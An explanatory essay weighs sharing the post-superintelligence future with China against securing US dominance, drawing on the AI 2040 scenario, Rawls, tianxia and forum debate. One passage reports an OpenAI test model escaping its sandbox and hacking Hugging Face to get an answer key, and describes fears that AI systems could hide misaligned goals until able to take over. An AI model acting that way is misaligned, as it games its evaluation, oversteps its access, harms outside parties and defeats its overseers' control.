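# Sharing the long-term future with China or securing US dominance: how to weigh the two

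## What is being compared, and why the question arises

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly every task, including research and strategy. Nobody has built it yet, but the leading laboratories expect to. Most of those laboratories are in the United States and their closest rivals are in China, so much of the argument about who should control ASI is about what the US government should aim for in its dealings with China.

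The United States could seek an agreement with China under which both countries slow down, build ASI cautiously and each keep a permanent share of the future. Or it could try to stay ahead and build ASI first, which may leave it in charge but, according to those who favour an agreement, carries a higher chance of catastrophe on the way. Choosing between them requires judging how likely the possible outcomes are and, separately, how good a world shared with China would be compared with one the US runs. Someone who thinks the shared world would be almost as good will accept it for a modest gain in safety, while someone who thinks China's share would be worthless, or worse than nothing, will want a much larger gain and may reject the agreement.

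### AI 2040 and its five plans

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, set out the choice in concrete terms on 9 July 2026 when it released *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario offered as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) counted six authors, including Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Both had worked on *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario that Vice President JD Vance read. In the new scenario, a US president faces five options around 2029, which Kokotajlo described in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Under Plan A, the US and China make a verified deal to slow down, so that artificial superintelligence (ASI) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Under Plan B, the US keeps racing and also tries to degrade China's AI, if necessary through sabotage. Under Plan C, the US uses some of its lead to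 put safety rules in place, but keeps enough of it to beat China. Plan D is the default, in which companies race as fast as they can. Plan S shuts development down.

An earlier use of these letters can mislead readers. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks plans by the political will each would need, and in its Plan C a single AI company, not a government, uses its own lead to work on safety.

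A plan can also lead to an outcome other than the one it aims for. Plan A aims at a shared future but could collapse into a race. Plans B, C and D point towards American victory but could end in a Chinese one, in a war, or in a settlement that neither side wanted at the start. Talks can come first under any of these three plans. Kokotajlo said that in the scenario's short versions of them, the talks fail because the US will not let China verify that the Americans are keeping their side of the deal. Plan S postpones the question of who gets what.

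### Why the first years might settle so much

Three further ideas carry the claim that the stakes are permanent.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to impose one's will on every rival. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2040* but is not one of its named authors, gives an example in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. If AI let the American economy grow by 150 percent a year while China's grew by 100 percent, and the two started out equal, the American economy would be about nine times larger after ten years. Alexander thinks a country that far ahead could easily crush the other. It might never need to, since a rival that foresaw the gap would have reason to give way.

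Lock-in occurs when values or institutions become fixed for a very long time. For example, a government could hand its army and police to AI systems and instruct them to uphold the present constitution forever. Ageing, bribery and sympathy with crowds are among the usual reasons regimes have ended, and none of these would affect the AI systems. Lock-in is not inherently good or bad, since it could produce a permanent dictatorship or a permanent, enforceable ban on slavery.

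A misaligned takeover happens when AI systems with goals people did not intend take control from humans. A small precursor came in summer 2026, when an OpenAI model under test used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its sandbox and hacked a separate company, Hugging Face, in search of the answer key. The model had a narrow aim, and people found out what it had done. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo worries that more capable systems with longer-term aims might see that their goals differ from their makers' and hide this until they no longer need to.

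Together, these ideas form an argument that the first years after ASI could settle the far future. Once AI does AI research, progress speeds up, and a lead of months can become a wide gap in ability. The leader turns that ability into wealth, and the wealth into factories, robots and weapons. A state whose soldiers and workers are machines has little need of anyone's labour, so its power depends less on the consent of ordinary people. Kokotajlo fears that governments could come to see citizens as "just mouths to feed". Whoever holds such power could write rules that later generations cannot undo, including rules about who may settle which parts of space. If all of that happens within a few years, governments' goals at the start of that period matter enormously.

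People who doubt the conclusion reject different steps of the argument. Some think ASI is a long way off. The AI blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, disagrees with them but grants that anyone who holds that view should oppose a costly slowdown. Others accept that very capable AI is coming but deny that it brings overwhelming power. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whose reaction thezvi collected, wrote of an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people, like him, who do not. Kokotajlo points out that predictions that AI progress is about to stall have a terrible record. That is a good reply to people who think ASI is distant, but it hardly answers Lee, who doubts how much intelligence can do when construction is slow, materials are scarce and opponents are armed.

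Lock-in can also fail even where dominance succeeds. A ruler with total power may choose to keep options open, or may leave the means of control to heirs who want something else. There is no precedent for this, so the comparison between sharing and dominance is best read as conditional. If the first years do determine the long-term future, the difference in value between the two outcomes extends over immense time and resources. If they do not, the choice still matters for the people alive at the time, but later generations could revise a bad result, and there is much less reason to gamble now for control of everything.

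### Three outcomes, and the usual mistake

This report distinguishes three outcomes. *US dominance* is an outcome in which the US government, US firms or a US-led coalition decides how the future goes and no rival can resist. A *shared future* is one in which the US, China and usually other states each keep lasting control over part of the resources of Earth and space, or rule jointly. *Chinese dominance* is one in which the Chinese party-state decides how the future goes. A takeover by misaligned AI is none of these, since no human government decides anything afterwards.

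The difference between a shared future and dominance is whether the weaker party can refuse what the stronger one wants. If China kept its flag, its courts and a tenth of the world's income, but only for as long as Washington allowed it, it would be living under US dominance, even though the terms were generous.

Under an agreement to share the long-term future, the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would not have unlimited power over the whole world. Yet the most common error in this debate is to argue against sharing by listing what the CCP might do with such power. The mistake is easy to make because people describe the competition as a race, which has only one winner. In Kokotajlo's account of the reasoning behind Plan C, the rules cannot delay the US by more than a few months: "Otherwise, China wins". Alexander likewise has analysts in the scenario warn that if the US slows down by itself,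 China will carry on and gain a dangerous advantage. This is a serious objection to slowing down alone, but it does not directly apply to a deal that slows both countries and lets each inspect the other.

A related mistake is to treat Chinese parity as Chinese victory. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic contrasts a future in which democracies hold a commanding lead with one in which the CCP is "competitive at the near-frontier". The company prefers the commanding lead and may well have good reasons, but China would not have won just by being near the frontier. Near-parity could lead to a settlement, to more years of racing, or to one side pulling away, and anyone who objects to it has to specify which of these outcomes they fear.

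A similar but sound argument against sharing is that it might *raise the chance* of Chinese dominance, for instance if China cheated on a deal and nobody noticed in time. This argument requires an estimate of how much sharing raises that chance, and the badness of Chinese dominance counts only in proportion to that increase. Advocates of sharing also make a mistake when they argue against US dominance by describing a misaligned AI takeover. Takeover is a risk of pursuing dominance, which is a separate matter from whether a world under secure American control would be good.

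### What "sharing" can mean

People who agree that the future should be shared may have quite different arrangements in mind, and *AI 2040* has examples of three.

The simplest arrangement is a division of resources. Each party receives territory, materials or regions of space and uses them according to its own values, with little say over what the others do. Alexander mentions that a discussion of what type of auction should determine "who gets how many galaxies" was moved out of the scenario's main text for fear of putting off Washington readers. If the division is clean, how good the American part is depends on what Americans do with it. The open questions are how good the Chinese part would be and how much the US would lose by having less.

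Joint rule differs in that both parties must accept a single set of decisions. In Plan A, the two governments together control the supply of new AI chips, move existing chips into data centres that each side's auditors can enter, and raise the permitted level of AI capability at the same time and rate. If an arrangement like that became permanent, the result would depend on what Washington and Beijing could both tolerate. Each side's veto might block the other's worst ideas, but it might also block good ones. The arrangement might also let the two governments protect each other from their own citizens.

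In the most modest arrangement, a state gets a guarantee of sovereignty and some benefits, but no real say in the larger decisions. This is roughly what *AI 2040* offers countries other than the US and China. Alexander calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who follow the rules and in exchange get data centres on their soil, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. If the US were well ahead, it could offer China the same terms. If the US could withdraw the guarantee at will, this would be US dominance with concessions. It would be a shared future, even if China's share were small, if China kept the means to resist or some mechanism beyond either government's control enforced the terms.

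These arrangements can follow one another. Plan A has joint rule in the 2030s and something closer to division afterwards, with guarantees for smaller states throughout. So a judgment about "sharing" means little unless it specifies the arrangement and the size of each share, since giving up half of everything is a much larger sacrifice than giving up a hundredth.

### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

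The size of the American lead matters because the leader would have to give something up. Alexander argues that China might sign Plan A partly because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

The US lead in AI models is short. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a Hoover Institution article of 12 November 2026, put it at six to nine months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, put it at a few months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the performance gap between the two countries' best models was around 3 percent, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state outlet with an interest in the story, but its figure is compatible with Wang's, since a small difference in test scores may take months to close. Kimi K3, which the Chinese firm Moonshot released in July, fits the same trend. It is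 an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, judged it probably the most capable Chinese model so far, and Moonshot claimed that its performance was comparable to that of the best American systems.

How China stays so close behind the US is disputed. US federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training their models on American ones, while analysts cited in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) give part of the credit to efficiency. If Chinese progress depends on American progress, as Kokotajlo also believes, then slowing American progress would also slow China's. Parrack also argues that a lead is worth little if a rival can copy or steal it overnight, and that American laboratories are not on course to secure themselves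 against a determined state.

The US is far ahead of China in computing capacity, by roughly seven to one according to Wang and about nine to one according to Parrack. But China is building quickly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a single Huawei site in Inner Mongolia grew from the equivalent of 41,000 Nvidia H100 chips in May 2026 to 81,000 in August, and projects 141,000 by early 2028. China's supply of chips limits it more than its supply of buildings. Another Epoch AI analysis compares Huawei with Nvidia, the American chip designer. It projects that Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per unit of memory will grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying these figures implies that Nvidia's lead in total computing power produced will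 fall from around 200-fold to around 100-fold. This ratio overstates the gap between the two countries' installed stocks because it compares two companies' production, but it gives little reason to expect China to catch up in hardware before 2028.

Parrack thinks the hardware lead is the one that matters. As AI does more of AI research, more computing capacity means more researchers and experiments, and in the wider economy and the armed forces it means more workers. The effect on research is weaker than a nine-to-one lead would suggest. A leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times the computing capacity of its Chinese counterpart, but because research can't be divided perfectly among many workers, Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. He concludes that the US could run its research below full speed, matching China's pace with a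 fraction of its own capacity, and use the rest for safety, security and ordinary purposes.

If he is right, the US could slow down for safety's sake and still intend to dominate. Offering to share would require more, because giving China a lasting share means giving up the prospect that a seven- or nine-to-one advantage in hardware will one day become decisive.

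## Choosing the standard: good for whom, and by which values?

People disagree about whether giving up the chance of decisive superiority over China would be a large sacrifice or hardly any loss, and they can do so even when they agree about China itself. In a 2025 online forum post titled *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a citizen of neither country asked why people assumed that AI loyal to the US government would be better than AI loyal to the CCP. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.) One commenter preferred China because it seemed more likely to spread the wealth, and rated fair distribution "at least 100x more important" than American free speech. Others preferred the US, because the CCP has never won an election or because of its police state in Xinjiang, the western region where most Uyghurs live.

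Part of that disagreement is factual. Another commenter pointed out that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism" and might not redistribute much, and better evidence could settle whether he would. But two people who agreed on exactly how China would run its share of the future could still disagree about whether to let China have it, because no evidence about China could show whether fair distribution is a hundred times as important as free speech.

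### Five standards

Someone who judges by total welfare adds up how well the lives of all beings go, wherever they live and whoever rules them. On this view, the value of a Chinese share of the future depends on the wellbeing it contains, and is negative if suffering outweighs happiness there. Present-day persecution matters mainly as evidence of how the same rulers would treat much larger populations later. Whether this standard favors sharing depends on how much wellbeing China would produce with its resources, and on whether twice the resources do twice the good (linear value) or less than that (diminishing value).

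People who put rights first object to domination, which means living under someone whose power you cannot check, even if they use it kindly. A slave with a gentle master is dominated in this sense. The objection applies to both options. A treaty could give a dictator permanent power over everyone who will ever live in China's part of space, and US dominance would leave the 96 percent of humanity who are not American under a power they cannot check. The choice between sharing and dominance then depends largely on whether rights are limits on one's own conduct or a goal to promote. An American who sees them as limits might refuse to sign the treaty because signing would make her country complicit in dictatorship, even if refusing led to more oppression overall. One who sees them as a goal would compare the amount of domination in each outcome, and might find less in a shared future.

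Fairness gives China a claim to a share of the resources in space, regardless of how well it would use them, because about a sixth of humanity lives there and has as good a claim as anyone else. But the Communist Party, which would exercise that claim, has never sought those people's consent in a competitive election. *The Legitimacy Barrier*, an essay from the China podcast Sinica, criticises Americans for assuming that legitimacy comes mainly from democratic procedures, and for never having faced the possibility that it "might not be universally defined". Many Chinese people may accept their government because of what it has delivered, but acceptance amounts to consent only if people can withdraw it, and a government with ASI could make that impossible. US dominance does no better by this test, since people in China, India and Brazil don't vote in American elections.

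Partiality to one's own country is also a respectable standard. Most people think it is acceptable to care more about their compatriots than about strangers, just as they care more about their own children. This gives an American a reason to want US dominance and a Chinese patriot the same reason to oppose it, so appealing to loyalty cannot resolve their disagreement. One American on the forum noted that "America First" is controversial among American intellectuals, while people in China were usually confused about what other policy a country could have. Partiality has limits, since caring more about your children does not entitle you to steal from your neighbours. It can also favour sharing, because a patriot wants her compatriots to survive and may care more about lowering the risk of AI takeover than about gaining extra galaxies.

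Finally, someone unsure which of these standards is right can give each some credence and avoid choices that would be terrible by any plausible one. This favours preserving several value systems, because a world with a single set of values loses everything if those values are mistaken. But it doesn't by itself support sharing with China in particular, because two governments are not a broad sample of human values. A free America whose citizens lived by many creeds might preserve more variety than two states that each enforced one.

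### Rawls on tolerating "decent" peoples

The American philosopher John Rawls made the best-known argument for treating some non-liberal societies as equals. In *The Law of Peoples* (Rawls, 1999), he imagines representatives of whole peoples choosing rules for their dealings with one another, without knowing how large or strong their own people is. Because they meet as equals, none would accept losses to their own people for the sake of larger gains to others. They would therefore not even consider the principle of utility, so Rawls disagrees with anyone who judges by total welfare. On his view, the US could not justify ruling China by the extra happiness this would create.

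For Rawls, tolerating a non-liberal society means leaving it alone and also recognising it as an equal member, in good standing, of the society of peoples. He rejects the argument that liberal states may always press non-liberal societies to change, by sanctions or even by force, because those societies fail to treat people as free and equal. In his view, this argument assumes what it needs to prove. He thinks people benefit from belonging to their own culture and taking part in its public life, that contempt from outside breeds bitterness, and that a society is more likely to reform in response to its own dissenters if outsiders respect it. Some readers object that a society cannot demand equal treatment abroad while it denies equality at home. Rawls answers that a government may consult the Catholic and Congregational churches as equals, even though only the Catholic Church is a hierarchy.

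Only "decent" societies qualify for this respect. A decent society has no aggressive aims and pursues its interests through trade and diplomacy. Its laws protect a short list of human rights, including subsistence and security, freedom from slavery and forced occupation, personal property, equal treatment of similar cases, and enough liberty of conscience that no religion is persecuted. Its people can recognise their legal duties as moral ones, and its judges sincerely and reasonably believe that the law serves the common good. It need not hold elections, but it must have a "decent consultation hierarchy", a set of bodies that represent every group. Members may dissent, and officials must answer their objections on the merits. Rawls illustrates this with an imaginary Islamic country, Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold high office but other faiths flourish and dissent has led to reforms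 for women.

The present Chinese state does not meet these conditions. The evidence on aggression is mixed. In its white paper *A Global Community of Shared Future* (2023), China's State Council Information Office promises that the country will "never seek hegemony or engage in expansion". But Tang's *All Under Heaven?* (2025) contrasts Xi's September 2025 pledge of a fairer world order with Chinese patrols at sea a few weeks later. Beijing has also never ruled out taking Taiwan by force. An opinion article in The Japan Times (2020) likened China to Rawls's "outlaw states", which violate other countries' sovereignty and their own citizens' rights.

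The failure on human rights is clearer. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. China also fails on dissent. It has consultative assemblies but imprisons prominent critics instead of answering them. Rawls remarks that caliphs often consulted their subjects only to secure their loyalty or gauge the strength of the opposition, and he would not accept that kind of consultation as enough.

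China could change. The Chinese state's official organising principle is democratic centralism, and Angle (2005) considered in *Decent Democratic Centralism* whether a reformed version of it might count as decent by Rawls's standard. But Xi has concentrated power further since then.

If China fails the test, it loses its claim to good standing, but the US does not gain a right to rule it. Rawls allows war only in self-defence or, in grave cases, to protect human rights. He also names Chile, Guatemala and Iran as democracies that the US overturned. A follower of Rawls could therefore deny that China is a full partner but still reject US dominance and accept a shared future as a kind of truce.

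Lock-in makes Rawls's tolerance of decent societies harder to defend. He accepts some injustice in them partly because he expects dissent to change them. If ASI allowed a government to freeze its institutions, tolerating even Kazanistan, his imagined example of a decent society, would mean accepting its injustices forever.

Many liberals already thought Rawls too tolerant. Tasioulas (2002) argues in *From Utopia to Kazanistan* that nobody need accept Kazanistan as the best the world can hope for. The philosopher Catherine Audard describes the complaint that Rawls's criteria excuse too many limits on human rights and that his theory becomes almost anti-individualistic. These objections rest on the thought that persons, not peoples, suffer under bad governments. The comparison with churches is weak for the same reason, since a Catholic who dislikes the hierarchy can leave. Rawls partly anticipates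 this by requiring decent hierarchical societies to allow and assist emigration. A right to leave might be the most valuable clause in any treaty that divided up space.

He also concedes that if hierarchical regimes nearly always turn out to be oppressive, "the case for liberal democracy is made". His own question is whether liberal peoples should tolerate a decent society if one existed. That is a reasonable question for a philosopher, but answering it does little to help someone decide how much of the future to entrust to an actual government.

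### Chinese accounts of a shared world

Audard also reports that cultural relativists make the opposite complaint, that Rawls extends a Western idea to the whole world. Chinese writers have their own accounts, and the most discussed is by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. It is based on *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), an idea he traces to the Zhou dynasty about three thousand years ago. In *Tianxia*, Zhao and Debray discuss whether the idea could work today.

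Zhao proposes a single world system that includes every nation, in which nations put reducing hostility ahead of maximising their own gains. His principle of "Confucian optimality" also requires that everyone improve together. This is stricter than a Pareto improvement, in which somebody gains and nobody loses. A deal that made the US ten times richer and left China where it was would be a Pareto improvement, but it would not meet Zhao's standard.

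Zhao denies that he wants Chinese values to spread everywhere or Beijing to rule. Under tianxia "the system itself is king", and he compares this system to Switzerland, where some citizens cannot name the president. Régis Debray, a French philosopher and Zhao's friend, is unconvinced. He believes unity always needs a dominating force, and he asks what language the world constitution would use, who would appoint the judges and where the capital would be.

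*All under Heaven* (Zarrow, 2025), a review of Zhao's book of the same name, describes the few institutions Zhao proposes. States would keep their sovereignty except on questions that affect all humanity. Everyone would have two votes on a proposal, one positive and one negative, and two committees of scholars, one from the natural sciences and one from the humanities, could veto the result. Zarrow does not think Zhao is making excuses for Chinese expansion. But he finds almost nothing in the book on how to reach such a world, and he thinks emperors used tianxia to make empire look legitimate. *Why "All Under Heaven" is Wrong* (Hopwood-Phillips, 2025) is more hostile and dismisses Zhao's latest work as empty. Other Chinese thinkers also want something different from the old idea. In *The New Tianxia* (Xu, 2015), the historian Xu Jilin acknowledges that tianxia was a picture of the world centred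 on China's central plains as well as an ideal of civilisation. Zarrow credits him with steering the tradition towards tolerance.

Anyone who followed Zhao would reject both US and Chinese dominance. They would also prefer joint rule to a division of space, because dividing it would create an outside again. Debray's questions would then become practical, because somebody would have to decide what happens when Washington and Beijing disagree.

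The Chinese government's doctrine of a "community with a shared future for mankind" is a foreign policy slogan. Supporting it is not the same as supporting a shared future in the sense of a lasting division of power. Chen, in *Community of Common Destiny for Mankind*, traces the phrase to a report by Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, in November 2012. The Chinese word means "destiny", but official translators changed the English to "future" because "destiny" made some foreigners think of expansion. China wrote the phrase into its constitution in 2018.

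According to the State Council Information Office, the doctrine means that all countries are equal whatever their political systems, that no single path of development suits everyone, and that "no country has the right to dominate global affairs". It also rejects "universal values" defined by a handful of Western countries, and it calls for AI rules that balance the interests of all countries, especially developing ones. Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026) reports that Xi used similar language at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, where he compared the members to passengers on the same ship.

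This moral standard concerns fairness between states and includes very little about the people inside them. Chen criticises it for placing individual rights below national interest and so helping to legitimise China's record at home. The Center for Strategic Translation reads it as a plan to reshape the international order in China's favour. In 2020, India and five Western countries objected to a similar phrase in a draft UN declaration. The white paper also claims that China has no record of colonisation or aggression, which is hard to reconcile with the Qing dynasty's conquest of the Dzungars in Central Asia.

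China's professed principles are weak evidence of how it would behave with a permanent share of the future. They do matter in negotiations, because a treaty guaranteeing the sovereignty of small states would commit Beijing only to what it has already endorsed in public. Rawls and the Chinese government agree that peoples are equals and that none may rule the rest, but they disagree about whether human rights limit what a government may do at home.

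### If there is a moral truth, and if there is not

Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks of them. Anti-realists deny this. On a common version of their view, values come from what people care about, or would care about after thinking hard.

If moral realists are right and careful reflection could discover the moral truth, the present values of the US and China matter less than their ability to learn. A society needs free argument to find the truth, and it needs rulers willing to act on it, since a ruler may understand what is right and not care. This favours US dominance if the US would remain open and the CCP would not. But even an open society can settle on a mistaken view, and a second society that reasoned independently might expose the mistake, provided the two kept talking to each other.

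If there is no such truth, Americans and Chinese might never converge on the same values, even after reflection, and neither side would be making an error by preferring its own ideals. The case for sharing would then rest more on fairness and on the gains from moral trade, in which parties with different values make an exchange that leaves each better off by its own values. For instance, China might accept a ban on cruelty throughout its territory in return for more of the distant galaxies. But anti-realism does not imply that all values are equally attractive or that people should be selfish. An anti-realist can care about every sentient being and detest dictatorship.

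Rawls tried to avoid the question by arguing from terms that different peoples could reasonably accept and leaving out claims about which religion or philosophy is true.

### A prosperous but unfree society

Suppose the two countries divide up space and China's part becomes rich and peaceful. People there are healthy and live as long as they like. The state doesn't torture or enslave anybody, and believers worship without fear. But the Communist Party makes every political decision, nobody can vote it out or organise against it, and AI police make sure this never changes.

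By the standard of total welfare, this is a very good outcome, and some people expect average welfare under the CCP to be fairly high. It falls short of a free society because of whatever unhappiness the lack of freedom causes, and because its people never discover better ways of living, which could be an enormous loss.

Someone who cares most about rights would think that a society whose people have little say in how they are ruled permanently wrongs everyone in it, even if they live comfortably. That person need not think the society is worse than none at all, since they can be glad its people exist and still think nobody should have such power over them. If US dominance would give the same people equally little say, freedom from domination is no reason to prefer it.

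Rawls would call this society a "benevolent absolutism", one that honours most human rights but denies its members a meaningful role in political decisions. It lacks good standing because it is not well-ordered, but it is not an outlaw state either. Someone concerned with fairness between peoples would probably let it keep its share, though someone concerned with consent would first want to know whether residents could leave.

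An American patriot would care mainly about how much the US gave up and whether its neighbour was dangerous. A Chinese patriot might prefer this society to a freer one under American control.

Someone who is unsure which moral view is right needs a way to combine these verdicts. To use invented figures, they might have 60 percent credence in a welfare view on which the society is worth 0.9 times as much as an equally large free one, and 40 percent in a rights view on which it is worth 0.2 times as much. The weighted average is 0.62. If the society were worth minus 2 on the rights view, the average would fall to minus 0.26, and the same person would prefer that the society not exist. Philosophers dispute whether different moral views share a scale at all, but the example shows that a morally uncertain person needs to decide how bad unfreedom is on the view that condemns it, as well as how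 likely that view is to be right.

### Two errors to check for

People often switch standards halfway through an argument. A critic of sharing might condemn China's part of the future because its residents would have no say in their government, then defend US dominance because it would make the same residents richer. He has judged one outcome by consent and the other by welfare. A supporter of sharing makes the same mistake if she excuses Chinese censorship because people are prosperous, but calls an equally prosperous world under American control undemocratic. People can use several standards, as long as they apply each one to both outcomes.

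The other error is to present national loyalty as an impartial judgement, usually without realising it. An American who wants the US to dominate because it is a democracy can ask whether he would accept dominance by a democratic India on the same grounds, and whether he would change his mind if American democracy failed. If he would do neither, his preference probably rests mostly on loyalty. Chinese officials should ask themselves a similar question when they write that China aligns its people's interests with those of all peoples, since the claim is only tested when those interests conflict. It is fine to want one's own country to do well, but a citizen of neither country, like the person who posted the question on the forum, has no reason to share that preference.

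## How good would a part of the future ruled by China be?

A part of space ruled by China could be prosperous but unfree, though it could also be freer, or far crueller. Anyone deciding whether to share the future with China needs some idea of how likely each outcome is.

The most direct attempt to answer this question is *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (2025) by Oscar Delaney, posting under the forum name OscarD. Delaney works in international AI governance, is not American and claims no special expertise on China. He judges mostly by welfare, and grants that anyone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake should be more pessimistic. His essay is about a world the CCP dominates rather than shares. Most of the reasoning also applies to a shared future, since it concerns what the party would do with the people under its control, but the presence of a free neighbour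 would change some of it.

### Why people there might live well

Delaney doesn't dispute that the Chinese state treats Tibetans and Uyghurs badly. But he expects nearly everyone in a CCP-run future, including digital people (minds that run on computers), to be culturally Han Chinese, because the party might assimilate minorities by force or exclude them from space settlement. If trillions of people live in that future, this century's victims will be a tiny fraction of the total.

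The arithmetic is right, but the party's persecution of groups today is also evidence of how it would treat groups it saw as a threat later. Those might include digital minds, which a government could copy, alter or delete with almost no effort.

Delaney argues that a government needs harsh repression only if it fears losing power. With ASI, everyone would know that overthrowing the party was impossible, so the party could tolerate some protests and hostile speeches. Tiny drones could disable anyone who turned violent, which would leave less reason to police opinions in advance. But he acknowledges that authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed even when firmly in power, and that free speech that cannot change anything may not add much to people's lives. He tentatively expects somewhat more personal freedom than Chinese people have today.

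Centrally planned economies have usually innovated less than market economies. Delaney thinks ASI might handle information well enough for central planning to compete with markets. He also thinks it would probably prevent blunders like the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's industrial campaign, which led to a famine that killed tens of millions. Overall, he expects average welfare to be fairly high.

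Surveys of present-day happiness give this some support. One of Delaney's readers cited the World Happiness Report, in which people rate their lives from 0 to 10. China scored 5.9 and ranked 68th of 147 countries, behind Taiwan at 6.7 and just behind South Korea at 6.0, but ahead of Mongolia and Indonesia. Another reader cited a 2023 Ipsos survey that ranked China first, though Ipsos polled people online and so missed much of the poorer half of the population. Chinese people may also be careful about what they tell a pollster. Still, one-party rule doesn't seem to have made the average Chinese life miserable.

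It is less clear that ordinary people would receive the wealth ASI produced. Joseph Chu, another of Delaney's readers, thinks a party that still calls itself communist is more likely to spread it around than the owners of American AI companies. There is some evidence that the Chinese government cares about workers. It has been publicising court rulings that protect people from losing their jobs to AI, according to *China won’t win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. But a commenter in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* noted that Xi bans video games and boy bands he thinks decadent, tells the young to "eat bitterness", and prefers to stimulate the economy through industry instead of consumption.

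Delaney worries that the Chinese Communist Party would have less reason to look after people once it no longer needed their labour. He thinks it would probably provide for them anyway, but he would be more surprised if the US let its people fall into deep poverty than if China did.

### Would secure rulers be milder?

The weakest step in this argument is the claim that security makes rulers gentler, which depends on why dictators are cruel. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that twentieth-century governments in Russia, Germany, China and other countries together killed over 100 million civilians, and that they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to keep power. He thinks most of it was meant to turn ordinary people with selfish concerns into willing servants of their rulers. If he is right, complete security would remove the smaller motive for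 cruelty but leave the larger one, and rulers would have much better tools for acting on it.

How good this part of the future would be depends heavily on whether the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) still wants to remake people. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al., 2026) says that the CCP long ago replaced Mao's fanaticism with pragmatic technocracy, though it still enforces ideological conformity. The political scientist Minxin Pei is more pessimistic. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Minxin Pei Warns China Has Descended into Totalitarianism* (2026), he argued that China is now closer to totalitarianism than to authoritarianism. An authoritarian government mainly wants people to stay out of politics, while a totalitarian one also wants to control what they believe and how they spend their private lives.

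AI already censors some political material. Researchers who audited a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek found that politically sensitive material often appeared in its internal reasoning but not in its answers. One reader of *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* suggested that the Chinese Communist Party might use AI to enforce loyalty and automate ideological conformity, perhaps better than people can.

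Dictators also fear the people closest to them. Mao launched the Cultural Revolution partly against colleagues he distrusted, when no popular uprising threatened him. Even if the public could not overthrow the party, its leader would still have rivals within it and could use ASI to watch every official constantly. Delaney's argument therefore works better for ordinary citizens who complain about the government than for officials who do.

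### Why most of the possible value might be lost

Delaney thinks that even if life in the Chinese part were pleasant, it would fall far short of what it could have been. He thinks the best futures depend on moral discoveries nobody has made yet, and may look very different from the present. A society that stopped revising its moral views in 1700 and then grew rich would have given its citizens comfortable lives but kept slavery. A society that stopped today might make equally large mistakes, for example about which digital minds can suffer or what kinds of life are worth creating.

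Delaney gives two reasons to expect China to make fewer such discoveries. One is its intellectual culture. He thinks that most of the recent widening of moral concern to women, ethnic minorities, animals and future people began in the West, and that Western moral philosophy is stronger. When a reader asked for a source, he admitted that the claim about philosophy rested on his impressions. Chu pointed to Mohism, an ancient Chinese school that valued human equality and the greatest good long before the English utilitarians. Delaney also concedes that American factory farming is awful and that kindness to animals may come with wealth. Another reader thought China's pragmatism might help it adopt meat substitutes sooner than the US, where they have become a political issue.

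Delaney also cites a ranking of charitable giving in which China came last of 24 countries, at 0.03 percent of GDP compared with 1.44 percent for the US, but he puts little weight on it. Chinese people often expect families or the government to do what charities do elsewhere.

His other reason is stronger. He expects power in China to stay with one or a few party leaders. New moral ideas usually begin with people whom the powerful would rather ignore, and even a brilliant Chinese philosopher would achieve little if those leaders didn't want to listen.

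One answer to this is that ASI could do the philosophy. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt commented that, if power is concentrated, the important thing is how those who hold it prefer to work out what to do, particularly whether they would use technology to make themselves wiser. Delaney replied that good advice might matter more than wiser rulers. But a leader still has to ask for advice that might contradict him, and an ASI built to defend Xi Jinping Thought might never offer such advice.

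Delaney also points out that Taiwan shares much of China's cultural heritage but is far more liberal and open to new moral ideas. This suggests that the obstacle is the party's system of government rather than "Chinese values". He doesn't mention another encouraging part of Taiwan's history, which is that a single party ruled it under martial law until 1987 and then gave up its monopoly on power. But Taiwan's rulers depended on American support, faced a growing opposition and lost their longtime leader, Chiang Ching-kuo, to illness in 1988. A government with ASI might face none of these pressures.

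### Wei Dai and the survey on eternal punishment

The reply that readers rated highest came from Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for proposing a forerunner of Bitcoin. He considered both futures "incredibly risky" and wrote that he was torn but "may actually slightly prefer" a CCP-dominated one, despite his family's history with the party. Delaney had noted that the moral schools he likes best are more common in the West. Wei Dai answered that the beliefs Delaney would like least are also more common there, such as the belief that some people deserve eternal divine punishment. He also doubted that Western government would survive AI, wherever the change began, and feared that Western subcultures might break away with vast computing power and live by their own rules.

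People who believe in hell leave that punishment to God today, but with ASI, someone could build a hell and fill it with digital minds. A small fraction of a civilisation's resources might be enough to create more suffering than there has been in all of history. Whether a share of the future is good or bad overall could therefore depend on views about punishment.

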